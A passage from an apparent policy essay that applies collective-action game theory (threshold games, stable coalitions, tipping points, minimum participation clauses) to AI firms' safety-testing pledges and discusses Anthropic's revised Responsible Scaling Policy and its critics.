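Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for how uncertain the threshold must be before cooperation breaks down. Suppose a group has bought just enough chips to be safe wherever the threshold lies. A player who holds back one €1 chip saves €0.95, because the chip would have paid that player €0.05. If the possible thresholds span 10 chips, holding it back adds a one-in-ten chance of losing €15, an expected loss of €1.50. If they span 20 chips, the expected loss is only €0.75, so the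 player gains by holding back. The saving and the expected loss are equal when the range is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

| Possible thresholds | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The break came where the theory predicted, although cooperation was already weaker in the second row. The figures in the first and last rows match those from 2012, so they probably come from the same games and do not independently confirm the earlier results.

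### The unknown threshold for AI safety

Nobody has measured how many firms must test their models, or how thoroughly, to make the industry safe. *One bad apple spoils the barrel*, an experiment on uncertain thresholds, describes the same problem in vaccination and security against terrorism, where more effort improves the odds but no one knows how much is enough.

If AI firms behaved like the students, they would make generous promises and carry out the cheaper parts. When the threshold ranged from 100 to 200 chips, 36 percent of players bought exactly ten, the number available at the low price. An AI firm might similarly run a quick set of automated tests but refuse to delay a release. This comparison assumes that the costs of safety work rise in a similar way and that a firm gets little private benefit from the expensive part.

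In Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, doubling the possible loss doubles the range of uncertainty about the threshold within which groups can still cooperate. Firms that expect a disaster to destroy them might therefore keep testing even when the threshold is very uncertain, provided that the loss is large compared with the cost of testing. More precise estimates of the damage would not help sustain cooperation unless they also raised the loss that firms expect.

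Although scientists cannot supply a known threshold, lawmakers can create one by announcing how many firms must test to avoid a strict law. This would remove the uncertainty only if the firms believed the announcement. The number might also be too low to prevent a disaster, since it would be a political choice.

Most of this evidence comes from students playing for small sums. The Innsbruck players earned about €10 each, and Barrett and Dannenberg's stood to lose €15. Executives have far more at stake, can negotiate for months and must answer to shareholders. The type of player also matters. In one experiment without refunds that Feige reviews, nurses reached the threshold more often than economics and business students, who more often ended up contributing nothing.

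## Whether a safety regime needs a critical mass

A testing pledge could have a critical mass even if nobody knows how many firms must test their models to make the industry safe. The critical mass would be the number of members above which firms stay because they benefit from membership, and below which they leave. Whether such a number exists depends on how one firm's decision to join changes what the others gain by joining.

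"Critical mass" has three meanings in this literature. In *Impact of critical mass on the evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods games* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2010), it is the level of effort at which a group's results jump, as in the threshold game. In the economics of treaties, it is the smallest coalition whose members gain by acting together. In models of tipping, it is the point at which enough rivals have joined to make joining worthwhile. A treaty-style coalition stops growing once it is just large enough to act, whereas a regime that passes its tipping point grows until everyone has joined.

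### Coalitions that no member wants to leave

Usually, no court can hold countries to a treaty they have signed. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, therefore studied which agreements countries would keep out of self-interest. Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, describe the standard model, which has two stages. In an AI version, each firm first decides whether to join the safety agreement. The members then maximize their combined profit, while each outsider maximizes its own.

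A coalition is internally stable if no member gains by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider gains by joining. If P(m) is the profit of each member when there are m members, and Q(m) is the profit of each outsider, the two conditions are:

P(m) ≥ Q(m−1) and Q(m) ≥ P(m+1)

A coalition that meets both is self-enforcing.

Suppose testing costs each of six firms c = 1, and every test is worth b = 0.3 to each of the six. If m members test, each member earns 0.3m − 1 and each outsider earns 0.3m. The members test only if testing raises their combined earnings.

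| Members | Do they test? | Profit of each member | Profit of each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | Yes | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | Yes | 0.8 | – |

A coalition of three does not test, because each test costs 1 and is worth only 0.9 to the three members together. With four members, each test is worth 1.2 to the coalition, so it tests.

No member of this coalition wants to leave. A firm that left would save the cost of its own test, but the other three would then stop testing, and its profit would fall from 0.2 to 0. A fifth firm would stay out unless somebody paid it to join, because the four will test without it and joining would cut its profit from 1.2 to 0.5. A coalition of five or six would lose members until four were left, although full participation would raise the six firms' total profit from 3.2 to 4.8.

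The lawmakers set the number four in the earlier example, but here it follows from the costs and benefits. Kolstad (2011), in *Public Goods Agreements with Other-Regarding Preferences*, gives the general rule that in the linear case the stable coalition has c/b members, rounded up to a whole firm. Here c/b is 3.33, which rounds up to four. Joining is also safer than in the threshold game, because a coalition of two or three does not test until it is large enough, so a firm that joins one loses nothing.

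This result assumes that members stop testing when it no longer benefits them as a group. If they had promised to test whatever the others did, the linear case would apply again and the coalition would break up. Real firms may not follow this rule. Anthropic, for example, announced its pause in November 2026 without making it conditional on a coalition of a given size.

Like the threshold game, the model does not determine which four firms join. The FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, makes this point in a text on environmental treaties, and adds that it is easier to see how a coalition forms when some members gain more from it than others.

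### Why larger gains can mean smaller coalitions

One might expect more firms to join when there is more to gain, but the model predicts the reverse. If the cost of a test stays at 1 and its benefit to each firm varies, the results for six firms are:

| Benefit of each test to each firm | Members of the stable coalition | Total gain | Total gain if all six test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 6 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
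| 0.3 | 4 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 5.2 | 15.6 |

When each test is worth more, it takes fewer members to make testing worthwhile, so more firms can safely stay out. Kolstad describes this as the intuition behind Barrett's result. An agreement can attract nearly everyone, but one that does usually improves little on what its members would have done anyway.

Cheaper testing can lead fewer firms to test. If the cost in the original example fell from 1 to 0.8, three members would be enough, since a test would be worth 0.9 to the three combined. The fourth firm would leave, and the total gain would drop from 3.2 to 3.0. Concern for others has a similar effect in Kolstad's model. Players who care about the whole group's earnings will contribute in a smaller coalition, which makes the stable coalition smaller. Without coalitions, the same concern makes players contribute more.

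These examples treat testing as all or nothing. In the FAO text's version, ten identical countries choose how much pollution to cut, and each additional unit costs more than the last. Without an agreement, each country cuts 40 units and earns 3,800. The stable coalition has three members, which each cut 120 units and earn 4,600, while the seven outsiders each still cut 40 units and earn 6,200. A fourth member would earn only 5,600, so no other country joins. The agreement achieves about 12 percent of the gain from full cooperation.

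A coalition of this kind holds together because the other members cut more when a country joins and less when one leaves. With these cost and benefit curves, three countries sign, however many there are in total. With other curves, anywhere from none to all of them sign. The only conclusion the FAO text treats as robust is that an agreement can do little for the world when many countries share the problem. That conclusion is less discouraging for AI, since so few firms are involved.

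Several small agreements may do better than one. Carraro and Siniscalco report that if countries can form rival coalitions, more than one usually forms, and that in one version of the model they divide into groups of three. With six firms and costs that rise as in the FAO example, one coalition of three would achieve about a third of the possible gain, and two would achieve almost two-thirds. By that reasoning, three American and three Chinese firms might do more with a separate pledge in each country than with a joint pledge that only three of the six signed.

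Laboratory evidence partly supports the pessimism. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, found that few players joined when members had to contribute whatever was best for the coalition. Less demanding coalitions did not attract more members, although theory predicts that they would. Groups did considerably better when each member could propose a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal became binding. A pledge that lets the most reluctant signatory set its terms may therefore achieve more than its modest requirements suggest.

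### Whether the others give up when one firm leaves

A firm that considers leaving has to predict what the remaining members will do. Carraro and Siniscalco assume that the remaining members stay together and choose the policy that is best for them. Other economists assume that the whole coalition collapses. Under that assumption, a firm that left the full coalition in the six-firm example would reduce its own payoff from 0.8 to 0, so all six would stay.

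Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, contrasts the school that expects only small coalitions with the one that expects everyone to join. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, objects that the second school relies on threats nobody would carry out. If one of six firms left, the other five would still earn 0.5 each by testing, and they would have to give that up to punish the firm that left.

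The objection is weaker if the members cannot continue without the missing firm, either because the pledge makes that firm's participation a condition or because their shareholders would not accept losing customers to that firm. It is stronger if stopping would embarrass the members, since a company that has told the public that testing prevents disasters would find it hard to explain that it stopped testing because a rival did.

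Commitment also matters for enlarging a coalition. In *Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (1993), Carraro and Siniscalco showed that members could use their own gains to pay more countries to join, and in some cases bring in all of them. This worked only if at least some countries were committed to cooperating, because otherwise existing members could leave as new ones joined.

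### When joining pays because rivals have joined

Airlines face a different problem, which *Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004) uses to explain tipping. In 1988 terrorists checked in a bag containing a bomb in Malta. Airline staff transferred it at Frankfurt and again in London, to Pan Am flight 103, which exploded over Lockerbie, Scotland. Nobody inspected the bag at either airport, because each airline assumed the first one had. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can therefore still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag from a careless partner.

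This danger reduces the value of being careful. Suppose that there are two airlines, and that an airline that doesn't screen its bags has a 10 percent chance of loading a bomb that destroys its own plane and a 10 percent chance of passing one to the other airline. Losing a plane costs 1,000. If the other airline screens its bags, screening saves an airline an expected 100. If the other doesn't, screening saves only 90, since one time in ten the airline would lose the plane anyway. When screening costs 95, each airline should screen only if the other does.

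Heal and Kunreuther also give an example with three airlines, one of which passes on far more danger than the others. Screening bags would cost each of the other two 85 and save each only 63 while nobody else screens. If the dangerous airline starts screening, the saving rises to at least 90, so both start too. Their expected costs fall from 433 to 85 each, and the dangerous airline's from 352 to 200. But the dangerous airline would not have moved first, because screening would have cost it 200 and saved it 162.

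Under some simplifying assumptions, the airlines that endanger the others most form the smallest group whose participation can lead the rest to join. This group is also the cheapest to persuade. For AI, this suggests recruiting the firms whose accidents would do the most damage to the industry, even if more cautious firms are easier to sign up.

Tipping of this kind happens only if a second disaster adds less harm than the first. If the damage from two bombs added up, screening would save an airline 100 whatever its partner did. The condition would hold for AI firms if one serious accident led to a ban or destroyed the public's trust, because a second accident could not do so again. It would not hold if each accident cost the firms a separate sum in lost sales.

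Other kinds of protection do not produce tipping. A person with a fully effective vaccine is safe from everyone else's infection, so each additional vaccination makes the next one less valuable. The same is true of research that others can copy. Even within one problem, other people's investment can either raise or lower the incentive to invest. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012), a study of investment in computer security, found cases in which every investment made the whole network safer, yet the incentive to invest fell as more people invested.

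### A tipping point for six firms

Suppose a firm's gain from joining a pledge, compared with staying out, is 0.3 minus 0.1 for each rival that remains outside.

| Rivals that have joined | Gain from joining |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 |
| 1 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.3 |

Membership is stable only when none of the six firms has joined or all of them have. If all six have joined, a firm that left would be 0.3 worse off. Any membership in between is unstable. For example, with two members, each would gain 0.1 by leaving, and with four, each of the two outsiders would gain 0.2 by joining.

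An organizer who gets three firms to join together can lead the other three to follow. The first three break even, so they have no reason to leave. A fourth firm, with three rivals already inside, gains 0.1 by joining. The fifth then gains 0.2 and the sixth 0.3. The critical mass is therefore three, and the organizer has to keep the first three in only until a fourth joins.

In the coalition model, a similar effort would fail. Persuading a fifth firm to join would not make the sixth any more willing, and the fifth would leave as soon as the persuasion or payment stopped. An outsider's profit rises from 1.2 to 1.5 when a fifth firm joins, and an outsider always earns 0.7 more than it would by joining. In the tipping model, the advantage of staying out shrinks as others join and then becomes a loss.

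Competition for customers does not automatically create a tipping point. Suppose each firm that releases its model without testing takes 0.1 from every firm that waits. A firm that waits loses 0.1 to each rival outside the pledge and gives up the 0.1 it could have taken from each rival inside. With five rivals, these amounts always total 0.5, so the firm sacrifices the same amount by waiting however many rivals have joined. Competition creates a tipping point only if a firm loses more by waiting when few others do than it could gain by not waiting when most others do.

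Members can also create a tipping point on purpose. Barrett (2000) explains that if signatories restrict trade with non-signatories, each country prefers to join once enough others have, even when the underlying problem is a prisoner's dilemma. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, included a threat of such restrictions.

### Two ways of applying the idea to AI

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) presents an early model of AI safety norms that combines a participation threshold with a form of tipping. The model divides 100 researchers into groups of up to 20, which could be laboratories or university departments. Each researcher starts with one unit of wealth and can give up a share c of it to follow a safety norm. If at least a set proportion of a group follows the norm, the group is safe. Otherwise, with probability r, everyone in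 the group loses a share m of their wealth.

From time to time, one of the researchers compares results with another and is more likely to copy that person's behaviour if it brought better results. Researchers also occasionally change behaviour at random, but they do not calculate their best choice.

Each group plays the threshold game again. Reaching the threshold is worth r × m, the expected loss it prevents. Suppose groups have six members and need four to comply, and c is one-fifth of r × m. Compliance then spreads only once about 37 percent of all researchers comply, after which it rises toward 80 percent. Leaving aside the random changes, these percentages are the two solutions of the mixed equilibrium. The lower one is now a critical mass, because below it researchers who ignore the norm do better on average and others copy them.

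In LaCroix and Mohseni's simulations, compliance is more likely when it costs less, when people expect more harm from failure, and when groups are smaller. It is also generally more likely when a smaller share of the group must comply for the effort to succeed. A low cost does not guarantee success, especially in large groups. LaCroix and Mohseni recommend starting with small groups and modest, separate proposals instead of one comprehensive code.

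The advice about small groups assumes that a group's failure hurts only that group. This may be reasonable for a laboratory's research ethics, but a disaster caused by one AI company could hurt all the others as well. The model also assumes that people who agree to the norm follow it. Its result on costs conflicts with the coalition example, in which cheaper testing reduced the number of members. The results differ because the researchers in LaCroix and Mohseni's model imitate one another and cannot make their compliance depend on the size of a coalition.

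A regulator that firms can choose whether to accept would face a critical mass of a different kind. Suppose that joining gives a firm benefits that outsiders do not get, such as access to certain markets, and that these are worth V × s, where s is the share of the industry's capacity that the regime covers. Following the rules costs C. The regulator fines firms that break them an amount F, but also fines honest firms by mistake with probability e. An honest firm gains by joining only if V × s is greater than C + eF, which means that coverage must exceed:

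s* = (C + eF) / V

If V = 3, C = 1, F = 10 and e = 5 percent, s* is 50 percent. In the earlier example of six unequal firms, the largest, with 40 percent of the market, would lose 0.3 by joining alone. If the second-largest, with 25 percent, also joined, each would gain 0.45. The four smallest firms together would cover 35 percent, which is less than s*, so they could not start the regime.

Only capacity that the regulator can check should count toward s. If the regulator could verify only three-quarters of what member firms did, those firms would need to hold two-thirds of the market. Doubling the fine would also raise the required coverage to two-thirds, because honest firms would have more to fear from a mistake.

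The formula assumes that the benefits of joining grow steadily with coverage and go only to members. If outsiders also benefited, as they would from a lower risk of disaster, greater coverage would give a firm no additional reason to join. The formula also covers only one firm's decision at a time and leaves out how rivals would respond.

### How to tell which model fits AI firms

The two models predict different behaviour, so records of who joins a pledge, and what happens to those who don't, could show which model is more accurate.

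| What to observe | If the coalition model fits | If the tipping model fits |
|---|---|---|
| Firms outside the pledge as membership grows | They do better and better | They do worse than if they had joined |
| The pace of joining | It stops once there are enough members to act | It speeds up after the first few |
| The end of a temporary payment for joining | The additional members leave | The members stay |
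| A firm that leaves when everyone is a member | It gains | It loses and has reason to return |

The most useful data would be on customers. Staying out of the regime is profitable if buyers move to whichever firm releases first while the others wait for test results, but it becomes expensive if large customers, insurers or governments begin to insist on tested models as more firms offer them. Data on how much, if at all, an accident at one firm reduces the sales of firms that did test would also help.

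The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic has warned investors that its precautions could slow it relative to less cautious rivals, which fits the coalition model. Amodei's account of companies that adopted a safety practice after losing recruits over it fits the tipping model, but it is one executive's recollection, and a firm could adopt that practice by itself. Nobody has published figures on how a firm's profit from testing changes with the number of rivals that test.

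A long list of signatories would not settle the question either. Barrett (2000) points out that every country may sign a treaty precisely because it requires too little, in which case the signatories themselves are free-riding. A pledge would be evidence of tipping only if it kept its members while requiring a sacrifice from them, such as delaying a release.

Different parts of a safety regime may also follow different models. Firms could still free-ride on test methods they can copy from rivals, but waiting for test results could have a tipping point if customers came to expect it. A pledge that covered both might then spread quickly as a testing standard while most members left developing the methods to a few.

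## Pledges that bind only if others join

In the coalition model, a testing pledge stops growing at four firms, because a fifth knows that the other four will test without it. Firms can change this by adding a minimum participation clause, which makes the pledge binding only once a stated number of firms have joined. A firm that stays out may then leave everyone, including itself, without the benefit of testing.

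Governments routinely use minimum participation clauses. Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012), in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, cite a survey of international environmental treaties in which nearly all had one. To take effect, the Kyoto Protocol needed 55 ratifications in addition to meeting a condition on emissions, and a convention protecting the North-East Atlantic needed ratification by every country on its shores.

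### How the clause changes a firm's choice

Each firm first decides whether to sign, and a neutral party counts the signatures. If the count reaches the stated number, every signatory must test its models; otherwise none has to. This release works like a refund: a firm that signs a failed pledge loses nothing, whereas a firm in the threshold game that paid for testing when too few others did lost that money.

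In the coalition example, testing costs each of the six firms c = 1, and each test is worth b = 0.3 to every firm. If the pledge requires all six signatures, each firm earns 0.8 when all sign. If any firm refuses, the pledge lapses and each earns 0. Every firm is pivotal, so none can free-ride. A firm also doesn't need to guess what the others will do, because signing earns it 0.8 instead of 0 if the other five sign and makes no difference to its payoff if any of them refuses.

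If a pledge among six firms needs only five signatures, one firm can free-ride. The five signatories earn 0.5 each and the firm outside earns 1.5. Every firm would therefore like to be the one outside, but if two stay out, the pledge fails.

Suppose the firms cannot agree on who stays out, so each signs with the same probability p. If exactly four others sign, signing gains a firm 0.5. If all five others sign, it loses 0.7, because the firm could have had 1.5 and gets 0.8. The two balance when

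5p⁴(1−p) × 0.5 = p⁵ × 0.7

which gives p = 0.78. At least five firms then sign 61 percent of the time. The same calculation for a pledge that needs four signatures gives a much worse result:

| Signatures required | Profit of each signatory if exactly that many sign | Profit of each firm outside | Chance that the pledge takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 61% |
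| 6 | 0.8 | – | 100% |

The last figure assumes that all six firms want the pledge. In practice, one may not value it, may have lawyers who advise against it, or may hold out for a payment. Any of these is enough to block a pledge that requires all six to join.

Whether to take that risk depends on how likely the doubtful firm is to sign. Suppose five firms have agreed to sign and are deciding whether to require the sixth as well. Its participation would raise the total profit of all six from 4.0 to 4.8, so the requirement benefits the industry as a whole if the sixth firm is more than 83 percent likely to sign. The five firms' own profit would rise from 0.5 to 0.8, so they benefit from the requirement if that likelihood is above 62.5 percent.

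The clause also depends on the firms letting the pledge lapse if too few join. If the sixth firm refuses, the other five could still earn 0.5 each by drafting a new pledge for five, and the holdout would then earn 1.5. The holdout therefore gains by refusing if it thinks the chance of a second pledge is above 0.8/1.5, or 53 percent. This is a version of Barrett's objection to threats that nobody would carry out. A clause that requires everyone to join is strongest when the firms cannot easily meet again, or when the remaining five would be unwilling to go ahead while the sixth sold untested models.

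### Whether a lower requirement helps

Gerber and colleagues tested both the clause and the second chance. They put 196 students in Hamburg into groups of four for ten rounds. In each round, players received 20 units each and could contribute any number to a fund that paid every group member 0.4 units for each unit contributed. Before contributing, players decided whether to join an agreement. If the agreement took effect, those who had joined had to contribute all 20 units, while the others could choose how much to contribute.

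Each player earned 32 if all four joined the agreement. If three joined, each member earned 24 and the outsider could earn 44. If nobody contributed, each player kept 20. Some groups needed all four players to join, some needed at least three, and the rest needed all four at the first attempt but only three at a second.

| Requirement | Rounds with an agreement of four | Rounds with an agreement of three | Total | Average contribution |
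|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 57% | 0% | 57% | 13.6 |
| At least three | 9% | 35% | 44% | 9.3 |
| All four, then at least three | 35% | 18% | 53% | 12.4 |

The lower requirement did not produce more agreements. The differences in the totals could be due to chance, but contributions were clearly lower when three members were enough. Players were less willing to join when the group could manage without them, which canceled out the advantage of needing fewer members.

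In the groups with a second chance, about three in ten second attempts succeeded. A player who refused at first in the hope of free-riding later could therefore expect about 27 units at best, less than the 32 from an agreement of four. One interpretation from Gerber and colleagues is that players took the first failure as a sign that somebody meant to free-ride, and so became less willing to join. If AI firms reacted the same way, a failed pledge for six firms would make a pledge for five harder to reach. That would hurt the industry after a failure, but it would also give firms more reason to join the original pledge.

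Some groups set their own participation requirement. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2006), groups of four decided in each of 20 rounds whether to form an organization that bound its members to contribute everything they had. Players first said whether they were willing to join, and those who were willing learned how many others were before voting. The organization formed only if all the willing players voted yes. The rules did not require all four players to join. Three members were enough to make the organization profitable in one version of the game, and two were enough in the other, which paid more for each contribution.

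Groups formed an organization in 43 percent of rounds in the less generous version and in 60 percent in the more generous one. Most of these organizations, 83 and 68 percent respectively, included all four players. When three players were willing and one was not, the three usually voted no:

| Players willing to join | Organization approved, three needed for a profit | Organization approved, two needed for a profit |
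|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 38% |
| 3 | 23% | 37% |
| 4 | 69% | 91% |

The three were giving up money, since in the less generous version an organization of three would have paid each member about 23 points if the outsider contributed nothing, compared with 20 if nobody contributed. But the outsider would have earned 44. Players may have resented this, or they may have been putting pressure on the fourth player to join, since an organization of all four paid 31.5 each. The pressure seems to have worked over time. One or two of the 11 groups in that version formed an organization in the opening rounds, and eight did in rounds 18 and 19.

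The two experiments differed in how much free-riding people tolerated. Groups in Hamburg often accepted an agreement with three members. The Amsterdam students in Kosfeld and colleagues' experiment could see how many players were willing to join before committing, and they used that chance to refuse. A pledge that lets firms sign, see how many others have signed, and then reconsider would give each signatory the same veto.

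The terms of the pledge matter as well as the number of firms that must join. In one experiment by Dannenberg and colleagues, members each proposed a minimum contribution, and the lowest proposal was adopted. Some players stayed out, and the members then offered less. When everybody had to take part in setting the minimum, groups often came close to the best possible result. Six firms that must all sign may therefore do better if they negotiate the testing standard together than if three of them write it and present it to the rest.

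### Six leading labs or the whole industry

All of these groups were small. In *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation* (2025), Detemple and Kosfeld repeated the Amsterdam game with 308 students in groups of four, eight and twelve. They adjusted the payments so that in every group an organization became profitable once half the players joined. A player who cared only about money would have behaved the same way at every group size.

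| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which an organization formed | 39% | 15% | 11% |
| Proposed organizations that included everyone | 37% | 12% | 2% |
| Approval when at least three-quarters, but not all, were willing | 44% | 11% | 13% |
| Average contribution out of 10 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

Detemple and Kosfeld conclude that organizations almost never form in the larger groups. This slightly overstates the result, since organizations formed in one round in seven, but the drop with group size is large. Players' attitudes were about the same at every group size. Around 20 percent always voted against an organization that left somebody out, but nearly always voted for one that included everyone. One such player is enough to block an organization, and at least one was present in 42 percent of the groups of four, 77 percent of the groups of eight and 90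 percent of the groups of twelve.

Players who stayed out were also harder to win over in the larger groups. When a few of them caused a vote to fail, they joined in the next round 45 percent of the time in groups of four and 28 percent of the time in the larger groups.

A group of six leading AI labs would fall between the two smaller group sizes in the experiment. If each lab had a 20 percent chance of refusing any agreement that left a rival outside, the chance that at least one would refuse is 74 percent. A refusal would be more likely still in a wider industry pledge. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund (2026) for the research organization GovAI, reports that 11 companies besides Anthropic have published frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. A group of all 12 would be as large as the largest in the experiment.

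Unlike the students, companies know who their rivals are and can see why one refuses to join, which should help them cooperate. But an AI company that stays out might take customers from its rivals while also benefiting from their safety measures.

The veto comes from the voting rule, so a pledge can avoid it. If a pledge takes effect once five firms sign, a firm that dislikes free-riders can refuse to sign but cannot stop the others. In an April 2025 draft of their paper, Detemple and Kosfeld warned that majority voting only appears to solve the problem, because many such problems arise where nobody has the authority to bind a minority. A fixed signature threshold binds only the firms that sign, but it allows the free-riding that the veto prevented. For six labs, the best compromise may be to require signatures from all the developers of the strongest models and let smaller companies join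 later, assuming the smaller companies cannot cause the disaster by themselves.

### Anthropic's change of policy on pausing

AI companies have not signed a pledge that binds only if others join. Some have instead put conditions about their rivals into their own policies, and Anthropic's are the most detailed. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Early versions committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready.

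Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, no longer contains that promise. It lists the measures the company expects to carry out regardless of what its rivals do, and more demanding ones it recommends for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic will keep its existing filters against chemical and biological misuse and publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Security strong enough to stop well-resourced thieves from stealing its most powerful models is now among the industry-wide recommendations. Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Williams and Freund note that the company did not lower any protection already in place.

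An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations that depend on its competitors:

| What Anthropic has good evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor is close | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
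| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

The promise in the middle row resembles a minimum participation clause that requires every serious competitor to take part. The free-riding models describe a case that the table leaves out, in which several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic makes no promise to delay in that case. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains the same three promises, plus a sentence added in April saying that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too.

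Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. It wrote in the new policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the most careless companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this had not yet happened. A Semafor report, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, quoted an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and noted that the head of Google DeepMind had voiced similar concerns.

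Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the new version. The company had hoped that when a model reached a dangerous level of ability, the evidence would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but longer studies did not show that it was high either. The political climate had also turned against regulation. Some of the old policy's safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

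The old policy also gave Anthropic's staff an incentive to convince themselves that a model had not reached a higher level of danger, because declaring that it had would have triggered very burdensome measures or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the policy's rewrite, estimates in his personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that meeting the highest security requirements could have meant stopping development for years.

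Critics accept much of this reasoning but object to how Anthropic changed its policy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed the company's honesty and did not want it to pause merely because it had once said it would. But he argued that people had relied on the promise and that breaking it makes later agreements harder, both among labs and between labs and governments. He wrote that the company should say from the start if a commitment depends on what others do. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader recalled more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Karnofsky replied that his own writing on such commitments had always discussed exceptions for careless rivals and had aimed at regulation, not a voluntary pause.

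Williams and Freund were at first negative about the new policy but became cautiously positive. They argue that a pause would have been a credible warning that could have moved others to act, and that a report admitting high risk while justifying a release will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the new reports that accompany it. But they had doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one that the company would abandon under pressure.

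Anthropic describes a collective action problem, in which firms would accept restraint if the others did. Karnofsky disagrees, writing, "I don't think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem", and does not find it plausible that the rest of the industry would slow down too. If he is right, at least one firm would refuse however the pledge was worded, and a clause that required every firm to join would never take effect. The record of Anthropic's policy is mixed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within months of its first version, but publishing a framework demands much less of a firm than pausing does.

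### Joining if others do, or leaving if one does not

The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy already allowed the company to loosen its restrictions, but only in an extreme emergency. Later versions allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach a dangerous level of ability without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals fell short, but under version 3.0 it begins with weaker ones that it will raise if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

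In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it announced the change and judged that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully. This gave OpenAI a right to leave, while Google DeepMind set something closer to a condition for joining. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 said that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others across the field adopted similar ones.

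With perfect information, the two kinds of promise would lead to the same result. A firm that joins only if all five rivals are careful and a firm that leaves as soon as one is careless would both be restrained when all the rivals are careful and unrestrained otherwise. The promises differ when a firm cannot tell what its rivals are doing. Suppose all five are careful, but the evidence about each has a 10 percent chance of being unclear. A firm that needs strong evidence about all five before it joins will have it only 0.9⁵ = 59 percent of the time, and will be unrestrained the other 41 percent even though every rival is careful. A firm that needs evidence of carelessness before it leaves would stay bound in those cases, but it would also stay bound when a rival cheats in secret.

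A right to leave also makes an arrangement fragile if a single rival's departure triggers it. Among six firms, one departure would then release all the others. If each firm is instead bound as long as three others stay, two can leave without ending the arrangement, though those two may free-ride on the rest.

A promise that depends on rivals' conduct has another disadvantage compared with one that depends on how many firms sign. If all six labs adopted the promise in the middle row of Anthropic's table, each would wait for evidence that the others already had strong safeguards, and none would have to start. With a signed pledge, firms can count promises before anyone has acted and then begin together. Signatures are also easy to count, whereas Anthropic itself judges whether a rival can argue strongly that its model is safe, and it saves money if it decides the rival cannot.

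If Anthropic decides to go ahead with a risky model partly because its rivals' models are risky too, it must still compare its safeguards with theirs in its published report. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must both approve the report.

In June 2026 Anthropic argued that an effective pause would have to include several labs in several countries, each able to verify what the others were doing. In the example, if verification cut the chance of unclear evidence from 10 to 2 percent for each rival, a firm with strict conditions for joining would be restrained 90 percent of the time when everyone was careful, up from 59 percent. "Pacing the Frontier", a petition that AI company employees signed in July, called for an international framework for similar reasons. Verification alone would not persuade a lab that prefers to race, so Karnofsky's doubt would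 still apply.

### Antitrust law

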